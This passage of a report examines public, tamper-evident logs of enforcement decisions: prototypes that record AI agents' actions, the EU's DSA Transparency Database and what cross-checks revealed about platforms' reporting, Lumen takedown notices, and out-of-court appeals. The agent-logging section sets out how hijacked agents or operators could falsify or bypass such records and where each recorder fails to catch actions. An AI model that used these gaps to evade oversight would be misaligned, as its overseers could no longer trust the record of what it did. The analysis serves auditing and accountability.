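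The people who check the logs can lose privacy too. A browser that asks for an inclusion proof reveals which site its user is visiting, and Chrome's random checks send Google part of the browsing history of everyone who opts in.

These drawbacks are tolerable mainly because certificates describe servers. An equally permanent enforcement log could hold a false accusation of fraud against a named person. If that person won an appeal, the operator could not remove the accusation and could only add a second entry recording the reversal.

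### Prototypes for AI agents

In 2026 several developers built prototypes that apply these techniques to the actions of AI agents. An agent's activity log normally comes from the agent's own software or the company that runs it. Anyone who hijacks the agent can falsify the log, and so can a company that wants to hide a mistake. The prototypes are mostly for agents that write code, change files or call online services, but an agent that investigates and suspends accounts would present the same problem.

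*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that intercepts each tool call and records it, from the intended action to its effects. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which keeps a log on the user's own computer for people who run agents at home. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs a whole agent run into a sealed file, meant to let an auditor replay the run using the model's stored responses. The system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) is the closest to enforcement, because it records how a filter applied a written policy to each request. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, in which the record is written by the online service that the agent calls, not by the agent's side. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and posts it to a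 public log.

| System | Who writes the record | What the developers tested it on | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Software at the agent's tool calls | Simulated agents, 38 real events and a test blockchain | No |
| PunkGo (Zhang) | A program on the user's computer | One desktop computer | No, planned |
| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | Software around the agent | Ten scenarios, plus an upload test with 314 machines | No |
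| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | The filter that applies the policy | One computer with one fixed policy | No |
| Sello (Figuera) | The service that the agent calls | One laptop with a mock log | No |

Tamper detection is the part of a public action log that works best. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. An ordinary log exposed none of these changes. A hash chain, in which each event contains the hash of the one before, exposed every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only the edit and deletion of the last event, because no later event contains that event's hash. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 events exposed those too.

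None of these layers could detect a fork, where the operator shows different histories to different people. To detect forks, the developers copied each root to a public blockchain, where the operator couldn't alter it. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum. Publishing less often costs less but leaves more time for tampering. At one event per second and one root per 100 events, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to rewrite the newest events before a root fixes them.

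Speed is a problem only if the record must survive a crash. A filter can return its decision a moment before it saves the record, but if the computer fails in between, no record of the decision remains. Beshane measured how much a program slows down when it waits for the disk to save the record first. Waiting cut the number of requests it handled per second from about 27,000 to about 240, and raised the typical delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds.

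Even at the slow setting, Beshane's single computer could roughly keep up with all the platforms in the EU's moderation database, which together submit an average of about 244 statements per second, though peaks would be higher. At Agent Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, half a year of those statements would take up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Cost is therefore a weak reason for an enforcer not to keep a tamper-evident log.

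Developers ran all of these tests on their own software, so the results deserve some caution. Beshane rebuilt RuntimeGuard-AI because the released software did not reproduce the performance reported in the first paper about it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew one measurement after finding a fault in the test material, and found that only two of ten tool-using runs completed on replay.

### Sealed records can still be false or incomplete

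Sealing a record protects it only from later changes. In NovaFabric, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. PunkGo relies on the agent to run a command and report the result, and it checks the report's format but not whether it is true. Someone with full control of the computer could also stop PunkGo, change the history and rebuild the tree. The owner would need an older root stored elsewhere to detect the change.

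If an AI enforcement agent wrongly linked two accounts during an investigation, a tamper-evident log would preserve the error, so the company couldn't quietly alter the record after a complaint. But someone would still have to read the log and recognise that the accounts were unrelated.

Completeness is harder to ensure, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not attempt it for this reason. They suggest running the recorder on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but have not built this. NovaFabric captured every expected model call and tool call in its ten scenarios, but scored only about 65 percent on a broader measure of the evidence each run should have produced, because it does not yet record some kinds of event. PunkGo leaves out actions that it refuses, so its permanent log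 would contain no record of an agent's fifty attempts to open files it had no right to see.

Sello comes closest to solving this, because a hijacked agent cannot forge or delete a receipt that another company has signed. Each receipt takes only about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 467 bytes to store. But an agent that does damage without calling a participating service produces no receipts. The log's operator could also withhold receipts, returning ten when twenty exist, and each of the ten would still pass every test. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log or using several logs.

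Also, only the owner can read a receipt in full. Others can see which service signed it and a code for the agent's authorisation, but not what the agent did. This protects privacy, but it makes Sello unsuitable, as it stands, for journalists who want to find wrongful suspensions. Figuera suggests that a regulator could hold a second key.

Another weakness of this arrangement is that a platform's AI agent suspends an account by calling the platform's own systems, so the platform would be signing receipts for itself. Only steps involving an outside party, such as checking the user's details with a payment company, would have an independent witness.

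Figuera acknowledges that no service has a reason to issue receipts in 2026, and puts adoption at zero. One suggested remedy is to withhold payment from any service that doesn't issue a receipt, much as browsers put pressure on certificate authorities by rejecting certificates that weren't publicly logged.

### Certificates compared with bans

Once Cloudflare's staff looked at the Fina certificates, they knew the company had not requested them. Treitz's proof depends on this kind of knowledge, since it assumes that the owner of a name has given whoever watches the logs a list of genuine certificates. Nobody can give readers of a moderation log a similar list of correct decisions, so strangers can't tell that the photographer's suspension was a mistake. In many other cases, such as disputes over whether a joke is harassment, the user and the platform may honestly disagree even when both can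 see the post.

The photographer also doesn't need a log to learn of her suspension, because she can no longer get into her account. The owner of a domain may never hear of a false certificate, because criminals use it on other people. A log on the certificate model would therefore help most with actions that the affected person can't see, such as a quiet reduction in a post's reach, a fraud flag on a benefit claim or a police search for a licence plate. That person could look herself up in the log and find an entry that made no sense.

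But she could look herself up only if the log contained something that identifies her. Replacing a plate number with its hash wouldn't hide it, because anyone could hash every possible plate and look for a match. Beshane gives the same warning about any field with few possible values.

The biggest difference between certificates and bans is who has to accept them. A certificate is useful only if browsers accept it, so a handful of browser makers could require hundreds of certificate authorities to log the certificates they issue. A ban takes effect on the platform's own servers without anyone else's agreement, and nobody yet refuses to honour bans that aren't logged. A suspension that the platform never reports to the EU's database still keeps the photographer out, and a regulator can punish the omission only after discovering it.

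Some kinds of enforcement do depend on another party. A city that wants to collect an unpaid camera ticket may need a court, and the court could refuse to enforce any ticket that came without proof of logging. Companies that share lists of suspected fraudsters could ignore entries without such proof. These refusals would be the nearest equivalents to the browser's rule, and they would work without an inspector searching for missing log entries.

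Punishment would be harder to carry over to AI enforcement systems. When Chrome stopped trusting Symantec, websites bought their certificates elsewhere and their visitors hardly noticed. Users of a large social network can't take their followers with them if they leave, so shutting the network out over bad logging would hurt the people the log was meant to protect.

A platform could still adopt the easiest part of the method without waiting for any of this. It would only have to publish one root a day somewhere it could not later edit, such as a newspaper's classified ads. Suppose the platform gave "account hijacking" as the reason for the photographer's suspension, then changed this to "spam" after she complained. If she had saved the original entry and its inclusion proof, she could show anyone that the platform had changed its reason.

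## Europe's database of moderation decisions: what the entries show and what cross-checks revealed

The platform that suspended the photographer would have to send its entry to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. It is probably the largest public log of enforcement decisions in the world. Researchers have tested it repeatedly and learned a lot about how carefully platforms report their decisions, but much less about whether those decisions were right.

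### What the law requires

Article 17 of the DSA requires every hosting service, including cloud storage and web hosts, to send the notice to the user. Article 24(5) requires only online platforms, the hosting services that also show users' content to the public, to file the public entry, and they must do so "without undue delay". A cloud company that deletes a customer's files must therefore explain the deletion to the customer but does not have to file an entry in the database. Article 17 exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which roughly means spam.

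According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database exists to allow scrutiny of platforms' moderation decisions and help monitor the spread of illegal and harmful content. FOSDEM's *Unlocking Transparency in Platforms' Content Moderation Activities* (2025), slides about free software for analysing the data, calls it a "near real time content moderation seismometer".

The duty applied first to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, and to the rest from February 2024. In June 2024 Commissioner Thierry Breton told the European Parliament that only one online platform had been submitting entries, according to Nordot's *Companies see backlog in DSA transparency database*. He presumably meant one of the newly covered platforms, since the largest had already filed more than a billion entries.

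The photographer's entry showed most of the fields. The ground for a decision is always either illegality or a breach of the platform's terms, and the decision can be fully, partially or not automated. The platform must also give the type of content, the date of the post and what prompted the decision. It may have acted on its own initiative, on a notice from a member of the public or on a notice from a "trusted flagger", an organisation with officially recognised expertise in illegal content. Stating the language of the content is optional.

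The database leaves out the content, the user's identity and the user's options for appeal. Every entry has an identifier, but only the platform can use it to find the post. The European Commission accepts one kind of public identifier, a product's barcode, which sometimes lets readers look up a banned product. The draft that ApTI commented on listed a "URL" field, but the final version has no field for the content's address. The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen has argued for links to specific items where possible. Adding a URL field would raise questions under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) cover how the two laws fit together.

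Entries also drop out of the search page after 180 days. After 540 days, the Commission moves the daily files to an internal archive and leaves only totals online. Under that policy, after mid-2025, anyone who wanted to recheck the database's first months needed a copy saved earlier. The Commission publishes a hash with each daily file, but readers can use it only to check that a download arrived intact. It doesn't protect against later changes as a certificate log does, because the Commission could replace the file and the hash together.

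### What researchers learned from the entries alone

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million entries filed in the database's first 100 days by eight social media platforms: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. These platforms filed only 24 percent of the database's entries, while Google Shopping alone filed more than a billion, or 68 percent. Later studies covered the same eight platforms.

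Some patterns in the entries seemed to reflect real activity. LinkedIn's decisions fell at weekends, when fewer of its moderators work and fewer people look for jobs. But many entries contained little information. None of the eight platforms stated the language of any post. About 83 percent of YouTube's entries had a keyword, but it was always "other", because YouTube had not finished matching its own categories to the Commission's. No platform recorded any restrictions on payments, even though YouTube is well known for cutting off creators' advertising income.

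X's entries were the strangest. X reported that it made every decision by hand, on the day the user posted the content, because the content was illegal. It classified 99.8 percent of the items as synthetic media, the category for AI-generated material, and only a handful as text.

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million entries from the database's first four months and found that 99 percent of the decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Much of the law on illegal speech differs from country to country, so this fits the finding that every platform except X cited its own terms, not the law, in more than 99 percent of its entries. They also found that decisions took longer when people were involved. For content restricted only in France, TikTok's median delay between post and decision was more than 30 days.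 The platforms may send the harder cases to people, so the longer times don't show that automation would have handled the same cases faster without more mistakes.

Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, collected 1.58 billion entries from March to October 2024 to see whether the amount, speed or type of moderation changed around the European Parliament elections in June. They found no general shift. They also examined several sudden spikes, including TikTok's suspension of many accounts on 10 May and YouTube's blocking of many advertisements for "other restricted businesses" on 21 July, but the entries were too vague to show whether either was related to politics.

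LinkedIn was the exception. On 11 September it acted on a batch of comments it labelled as election misinformation, with less automation than usual. The dates showed that users had posted the comments about 45 days earlier, between the Parliament elections and the vote on the Commission's president. Shahi and colleagues could work this out only because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category. For the other platforms, they couldn't tell whether moderation had stayed the same or had changed in ways that didn't show up in the database.

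Thousands of entries also had impossible dates. On one day in May, TikTok filed more than 12,000 entries in which the moderation date was earlier than the posting date. These were only about 0.1 percent of the day's total, but a simple automatic check would have rejected them all.

A year after the launch, the eight platforms were still putting an average of about 41 percent of their decisions in the catch-all category "scope of platform service", compared with 43 percent at the start. In July 2025 the European Commission renamed the category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". By September 2026 it was the most reported kind of violation in the whole database, according to the home page of the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*.

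### The 2026 cross-check against transparency reports

The platforms' transparency reports provide a second record of the same decisions. Researchers compared the two records from the beginning, but the reports differed in format and period. From 1 July 2025, the European Commission required a common template and adjusted the database to match, according to its *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Platforms published the first reports on the new template in early 2026.

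In a much larger comparison in May 2026, Trujillo and colleagues downloaded all 630 million entries that the eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025 and checked them against the reports for the same six months. For the main test, they compared the two counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms. These actions make up most of the entries, and the two counts should match.

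| Platform | Entries in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) | Difference (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −12.06 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +2.83 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.86 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +15.77 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +19.10 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +89.51 |
| X | None | 20.87 | +20.87 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 | +29.78 |
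| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.73 |

YouTube reported nearly 180 times as many actions on users' content as it entered in the database. The ratio was just under 30 for Snapchat and LinkedIn and only about 1.5 for TikTok, but TikTok is so active that it still has by far the largest absolute gap. Across these four platforms and X, about 163 million reported actions have no matching entry.

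Filing under another heading cannot explain the missing actions. Snapchat evidently filed some of them that way, since it attributed 1.76 million entries to notices from the public but reported only 2,961 such actions. But it filed only 2.45 million entries altogether, far short of its gap of 19 million. LinkedIn filed 0.18 million entries of all kinds and X 0.22 million, and TikTok's total was barely higher than the figure in the table. YouTube filed fewer than three million, excluding those about advertisements.

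The exemption for spam is a more likely explanation. A platform could lawfully count a spam removal in its report without filing a statement of reasons for it. Spam and platform manipulation made up 95 percent of the account actions in X's 2023 report, so the exemption might explain much of X's gap. It can hardly explain the gaps at all five platforms, and outsiders cannot measure how much it does explain. They also cannot tell from the counts whether users received their own notices.

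The platforms' reports and the database also differed in the smaller categories. X reported 388,095 actions after notices from the public and 922 after notices from trusted flaggers, but the database had no corresponding entries for either. YouTube reported 84 actions after notices from trusted flaggers but entered one in the database.

Many entries arrived late. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, then worked through a backlog with a median delay of 30.9 days. Anyone using the database to follow a crisis on X would have had to wait about a month.

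The records were also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't label any entries as fully automated. They had done the same in 2023, when Meta reported that software had automatically removed 46.7 million items on Facebook, or 94 percent of the total. The two platforms file roughly 6 percent of the database's entries, so their labeling alone could make the Commission's figure of 43 percent fully automated decisions up to six percentage points too low.

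Trujillo and colleagues allowed for this by counting partially automated decisions as automated. Even then, Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube reported far more automation than their entries showed. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's h, which compares two shares p₁ and p₂:

h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|

The measure runs from 0, when the two shares are equal, to π, when one is 0 percent and the other is 100 percent. For YouTube's advertisements it was 1.5, about the value for shares of 23 percent and 90 percent. Yet the two counts of those advertisements differed by less than 2 percent, which shows that a log can be nearly complete and still be wrong about who made the decisions.

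### Honest confusion and misreporting

The form causes some of these problems. It has no option for decisions that target an account rather than a post, so more than 75 percent of Meta's entries give the content type as "other", with a note that they concern accounts. The date field can hold either the day someone posted an item or the day they opened an account. An account can therefore appear to have broken the rules for ten years before Facebook acted, when it may only have been opened ten years earlier.

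Other errors look like honest mistakes. In 2023 Snapchat credited several hundred decisions to trusted flaggers before the EU had appointed any. Snapchat already had its own programme with the same name.

The automation missing from Meta's entries is harder to judge. Meta has said people check the accuracy of its systems, and Trujillo and colleagues suggested in 2025 that Meta might call its decisions "partially automated" for this reason. They disagreed with that reading because nobody takes part in the individual decision, and I agree. If occasional spot checks made a decision partly human, almost no moderation system would count as fully automated, and the database field would be useless. Still, the Commission has never defined the term precisely enough to settle this, and Meta's reports describe the automation openly.

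X has no comparable excuse. In its 2023 report, it attributed 36.5 percent of its actions on content and 74.3 percent of those on accounts to automation, but it reported no automated actions in its database entries for an overlapping period. In the second half of 2025, it still marked nearly all of its entries as manual and dated the decisions to the day of the post. Almost all of the roughly 218,000 entries concerned synthetic media and only a few dozen concerned text, although the platform consists largely of text. Software that filled in the same default values every time would produce this pattern, and so would a company that didn't care what it submitted.

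The 2026 study scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X received 1.00 for its database entries but 4.67 for its transparency report, tying with Facebook and Instagram for the highest report score among the eight platforms. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two. That would make deliberate concealment less likely, since X itself published the figures that contradict its entries. But the entries had hardly changed in two years, even though several published studies had pointed out the problem, so by 2025 it could no longer be explained as an early mistake.

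The gaps in the counts are too large to be typing errors. The spam exemption may explain part of them, but none of the five platforms' public records is detailed enough to show how much.

This method cannot detect decisions that a platform left out of both records, because the platform supplies both and their counts would still match. The reports also contain odd figures. YouTube's implies 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, and X's lists more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

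### How accurate the platforms say they are

The new reports also include figures on how well automated moderation works. Davy had argued in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate, and that the public needs figures for precision and recall, the latter being the share of actual violations that the software caught. Accuracy is the share of all decisions, including those to leave content alone, that were correct.

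The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. The last is a calculation from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
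| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The calculation works as follows. Let v be the share of tested items that broke the rules, p the precision and r the recall. The software misses v(1 − r) of the items. It correctly catches vr, and for each correct catch it makes (1 − p)/p false ones. All errors together must equal what accuracy leaves over:

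1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p]

For TikTok this gives 0.082 = v × 0.085, so v is about 0.96, meaning that about 96 percent of the items in TikTok's test broke the rules. That can't be true of ordinary TikTok videos, so TikTok must have tested its software mainly on material that people or software had already picked out. Its recall of 93.8 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well the software finds violations that nobody noticed.

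YouTube seems to have tested its software on a sample closer to everything its users upload, in which about 1 percent of items broke the rules. The software caught only about three violations in every 2,000, yet its accuracy looks excellent, because a program that never removed anything would also have been right 98.9 percent of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor figure for comparing platforms, and recall is almost as bad because the platforms used different test samples.

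Snapchat reported 94 percent precision, 95 percent recall and 84 percent accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. At that precision, false positives can make up at most 6 percent of all items, and at that recall, missed violations can make up at most 5 percent. Accuracy should therefore be at least 89 percent. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or tests in different ways.

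Platforms also define a correct decision differently. In earlier reports, TikTok counted a removal as an error only if it reinstated the item after an appeal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine?*. Removals that nobody appealed therefore counted as correct. Google checked samples instead, which is sounder but makes the platforms' error rates harder to compare. Overturn rates from out-of-court dispute bodies come from outside the companies, but they cover only the cases that users bring.

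The DSA requires a breakdown by official EU language, which could expose systems that work well on average but badly for a minority. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Even full compliance would not have revealed the failures in Arabic that EFF described, because Arabic is not an official EU language.

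### Whether the database is worth the trouble

Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, assessed the database against its three legal aims of transparency, scrutiny of decisions and monitoring of illegal content, and concluded that it falls short. Their case is strong on the last aim, because the entries cannot be used to count illegal posts. Most of the eight platforms record illegal posts as violations of their own terms, and only Snapchat regularly marks content as breaking both its terms and the law, which it did in 28.9 percent of cases.

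Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million entries and warned that platforms could use the database merely to appear compliant. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly describes platforms' engagement with reporting under the Digital Services Act (DSA) as "ceremonial". ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the DSA one of the most ambitious frameworks for content moderation so far, but recommends improving its transparency.

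The log also takes effort to fill and to read. Platforms had only a few months after a public consultation in 2023 to translate their internal records into the Commission's categories. Readers face about four terabytes of daily files, according to *EU DSA*, an independent website that condenses them into monthly totals, and most of that data concerns marketplace listings. Storing entries takes few resources, as the tests of tamper-evident logs showed. Deciding what each entry should say is harder, and platforms have saved effort on that step.

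Papaevangelou and Votta defend the database despite its faults, because it lets researchers and campaigners observe platforms in ways that were impossible before. The case of X supports them, since without individual entries nobody outside the company could have seen that it was giving the EU two incompatible accounts of its moderation. But while the published studies have exposed bad records, none identified a user whose post or account a platform had wrongly restricted, and none could have, because the entries don't include the moderated content.

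### What regulators have done with the findings

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly penalised a platform over a discrepancy found in the database. X came closest. The Commission opened proceedings against it in December 2023, partly for poor transparency, according to Shahi and colleagues. Two years later, X became the first company that the Commission found in breach of the DSA. BEUC's *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025) lists the grounds as deceptive design, opaque advertising and barriers to researchers' access to data, which do not include the database entries claiming that X did everything by hand.

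Later enforcement focused on other issues. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* (2026) reports that Temu, an online marketplace, was fined for a weak assessment of the risks on its site. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) identifies risk assessments, children's safety and addictive design as the year's main themes. A national regulator did accuse eBay of breaking Article 17, in a case that began in January 2026. But that case arose from users' complaints, the regulator's own inquiries and evidence from a French consumer authority, and there is no sign that the public log played a part.

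The Commission has mostly tried to improve the forms. It checks the database for consistency, and in 2025 it aligned the categories with those of the transparency reports, which made the large cross-check possible. Trujillo and colleagues also want it to make more fields compulsory, separate accounts from content and define the degrees of automation. They want software to check the transparency reports before publication, too. On 2 December 2026 the Commission met the largest platforms and national regulators to discuss the database and the reports, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

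## Judging the same decisions again: takedown notices and appeals

Outsiders can measure an enforcer's mistakes if they can see the disputed material and judge it again. They have done this with copyright complaints, which must identify the page at issue, and with appeals, where a reviewer can ask the platform for the post.

### Takedown notices in Lumen

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a copyright holder who finds a pirated film can send a notice to the company that hosts it or links to it. The company avoids liability if it removes the material promptly, and the person who posted it can object with a counter-notice.

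Lumen, a research project that Wendy Seltzer founded in 2002, collects copies of these notices, along with court orders and complaints about trademarks, defamation and privacy. By the summer of 2019 it held about twelve million notices, which listed close to four billion web addresses. Google, Wikipedia and others contribute voluntarily. Lumen doesn't check whether the claims are valid.

Lumen records what somebody demanded and not always what the company did, so it isn't quite an action log. Google, for example, sends Lumen copies of notices whether or not it complied with them. But a typical copyright notice names the complainant, the work and the web address of the disputed material. A reader can open the page and compare it with the claim, which nobody can do with an entry in the EU's database.

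### A hand check of 1,826 requests

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) made this comparison on a large scale in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They obtained 288,675 notices from May to October 2013. One notice can list hundreds of addresses, so these contained 108 million requests, 99.8 percent of them about Google's web search. They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests, all of which appeared to come from automated systems. Law students examined each one by hand, using a detailed handbook.

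In 4.2 percent of the requests, the material was plainly not the work the sender claimed. A request about the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* pointed to *Anchorman*, and one about a song by the singer Usher pointed to a film called *House of Usher*. That rate implies about 4.5 million such requests across the half-year. The usual formula for a sample of this size gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, which puts the number between roughly 3.6 and 5.5 million.

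The study's better-known figure is that 28.4 percent of requests raised clear questions about their validity. Of all requests, 15.4 percent might not have met the law's formal requirements, such as identifying the work properly, 7.3 percent targeted material that might have counted as fair use, and 2.3 percent concerned something other than copyright. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that a questionable request can still be correct, and a critique on a University of Akron blog argues that these requests are "not nearly so questionable". The 4.2 percent figure is harder to dispute, because a demand to remove *Anchorman* as a copy of a different film is clearly mistaken.

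The figure may also be too low. In 26 percent of cases the material had disappeared before the students looked, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else showed otherwise. Google had also withheld duplicates and some of the requests it had refused. However, Google has to process these notices and helped pay for the study, which could have biased the figure upward. The researchers state that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication.

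The sample shows how often senders were wrong, but not how often Google granted their mistaken requests. Urban and colleagues cite Google's own figure that it granted 97.5 percent of all requests. If that rate held for these six months, Google refused at most one in eleven of the questionable requests.

The researchers could spot some errors without opening any page. The company MarkMonitor sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had shut down in 2012, evidently because its software was working from an old list. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests about Google's image search, where most senders were individuals and small businesses, 70.2 percent were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests. Without that person, the share was 36.8 percent, still higher than for the automated requests. The researchers could calculate this second figure because the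 notices named their senders.

### Forged orders and backdated articles

Later users of Lumen looked for deliberate abuse. In 2016 the law professor Eugene Volokh heard of a few forged court orders sent to search companies to get pages removed. He then used Lumen to examine thousands of other orders. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* reports that the problem was larger than anyone had understood. Each order includes the court and the case, so readers can check a doubtful one with the court.

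The Wall Street Journal also used the Lumen database to find false copyright claims sent to Google, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Lumen database enables Wall Street Journal investigation* (2020) describes. One way to make a false claim is to copy an embarrassing news article, give the copy an earlier date, and report the original as the infringement. In 2024, Latin American journalists described convicted criminals using this trick to erase coverage of themselves, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Also in 2024, Lumen's staff found what looked like a coordinated campaign of fraudulent notices against articles about a Russian Olympian.

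Genuine demands can also be newsworthy. In 2021 the journalist Aroon Deep used the database to reveal that India's government had asked for hundreds of tweets critical of its handling of COVID-19 to be removed, as Harvard Law School's *Shine on* recounts.

These investigations are consistent with the theory that a log needs readers with time and a motive, but they don't show how much abuse those readers missed. Lumen also can't correct the abuse they find, because it has no power to restore a page or send a counter-notice on the owner's behalf.

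### Who can see the full address

Most people can't repeat this work, because Lumen gives the general public only one full notice per email address every 24 hours. At that rate, a reader with one address would need almost five years to open the 1,766 notices that contained the 2016 sample's 1,826 requests. Lumen gives researchers wider access, but generally only if they are individuals or non-profit organisations that plan to publish journalism, academic work or policy research. Hacking But Legal's *Lumen's Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* objects that this lets Lumen decide which investigations happen.

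There are good reasons for some limit. A complete list of addresses from copyright notices would also be a directory of pirated films. For defamation complaints, Google generally withholds the complainant's name but shares the reported addresses, which could lead readers to the page the complainant wanted hidden.

The gaps in what companies contribute are harder to defend. Lumen holds only what each company chooses to share, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could stop sending copies.

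An address is also more useful in Lumen than it would be in most moderation logs, because when Google removes a search result, the page usually stays online and a reader can still visit it. To judge a post that a platform has deleted, a reader would need a copy that someone had kept.

### Appeals outside the platform

The platform often has that copy, and Article 21 of the DSA lets users have someone else look at it by taking their dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. There were eleven such bodies by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026).

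Users can take a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, by filling in a short form at no charge. Staff check that the dispute falls within the centre's remit and ask the platform for the content. Reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform hasn't sent the content after 30 days, the centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour without having judged the case. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but they don't have to follow the decision.

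The process can work well. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The reviewers saw the picture and disagreed with Meta, which restored it in March 2026. The process would probably not have helped the invented photographer with the suspended account, because at that time the centre did not accept cases about impersonation or hacked accounts.

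Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in 74 percent of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Those cases were a small part of the total, since staff initially judged just over 19,600 disputes eligible and reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions (EconoTimes, *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases*, 2026).

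Much of this loss occurs because platforms refuse or fail to hand over content. The centre asked Google for more than 850 items that were no longer public and received two. In October 2025 YouTube, which Google owns, said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for YouTube to share users' data with it (The Sun Malaysia, *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, 2025). The two sides later finalised a data-sharing agreement, which should have largely resolved that objection.

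Default decisions can make appeal results look far more conclusive than they are. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59 percent. It decided another 7,378 cases by default. Including these would raise users' success rate to 88 percent, but that figure would mostly measure how often platforms failed to supply the evidence.

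A successful complaint may also change nothing. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate-speech complaints from three civil-society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

### How 74 percent and 97.6 percent can both be true

An overturn rate of 74 percent can be compatible with TikTok's own figure of 97.6 percent precision, because people don't appeal at random.

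Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 removals with a precision of 97.6 percent, so 976,000 are right and 24,000 are wrong. Suppose also that 5 percent of people whose content was wrongly removed appeal to an outside body, compared with 0.04 percent of people whose content was rightly removed, and that the reviewers always judge correctly.

| | Removals | Share appealed | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
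| Wrong | 24,000 | 5% | 1,200 |
| Right | 976,000 | 0.04% | 390 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,590 |

The reviewers overturn 1,200 of the 1,590 decisions, or about 75 percent. Meanwhile, 22,800 people with a valid complaint never appeal.

The example shows only that the figures can fit together, and it needs a strong assumption to do so. People with a wrong removal have to be 125 times as likely to appeal as everyone else. If w is the share of removals that are wrong and k is how many times likelier those people are to appeal, the share of appeals that succeed is:

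kw / (kw + 1 − w)

The same success rate of 75 percent can therefore come from very different platforms:

| How many times likelier people are to appeal a wrong removal | Share of all removals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 125 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 1 | 75% |

People outside the platforms don't know the true value of k, so they can't use an overturn rate to confirm or refute a claimed precision. They could do so with a random sample of removals that included the removed content.

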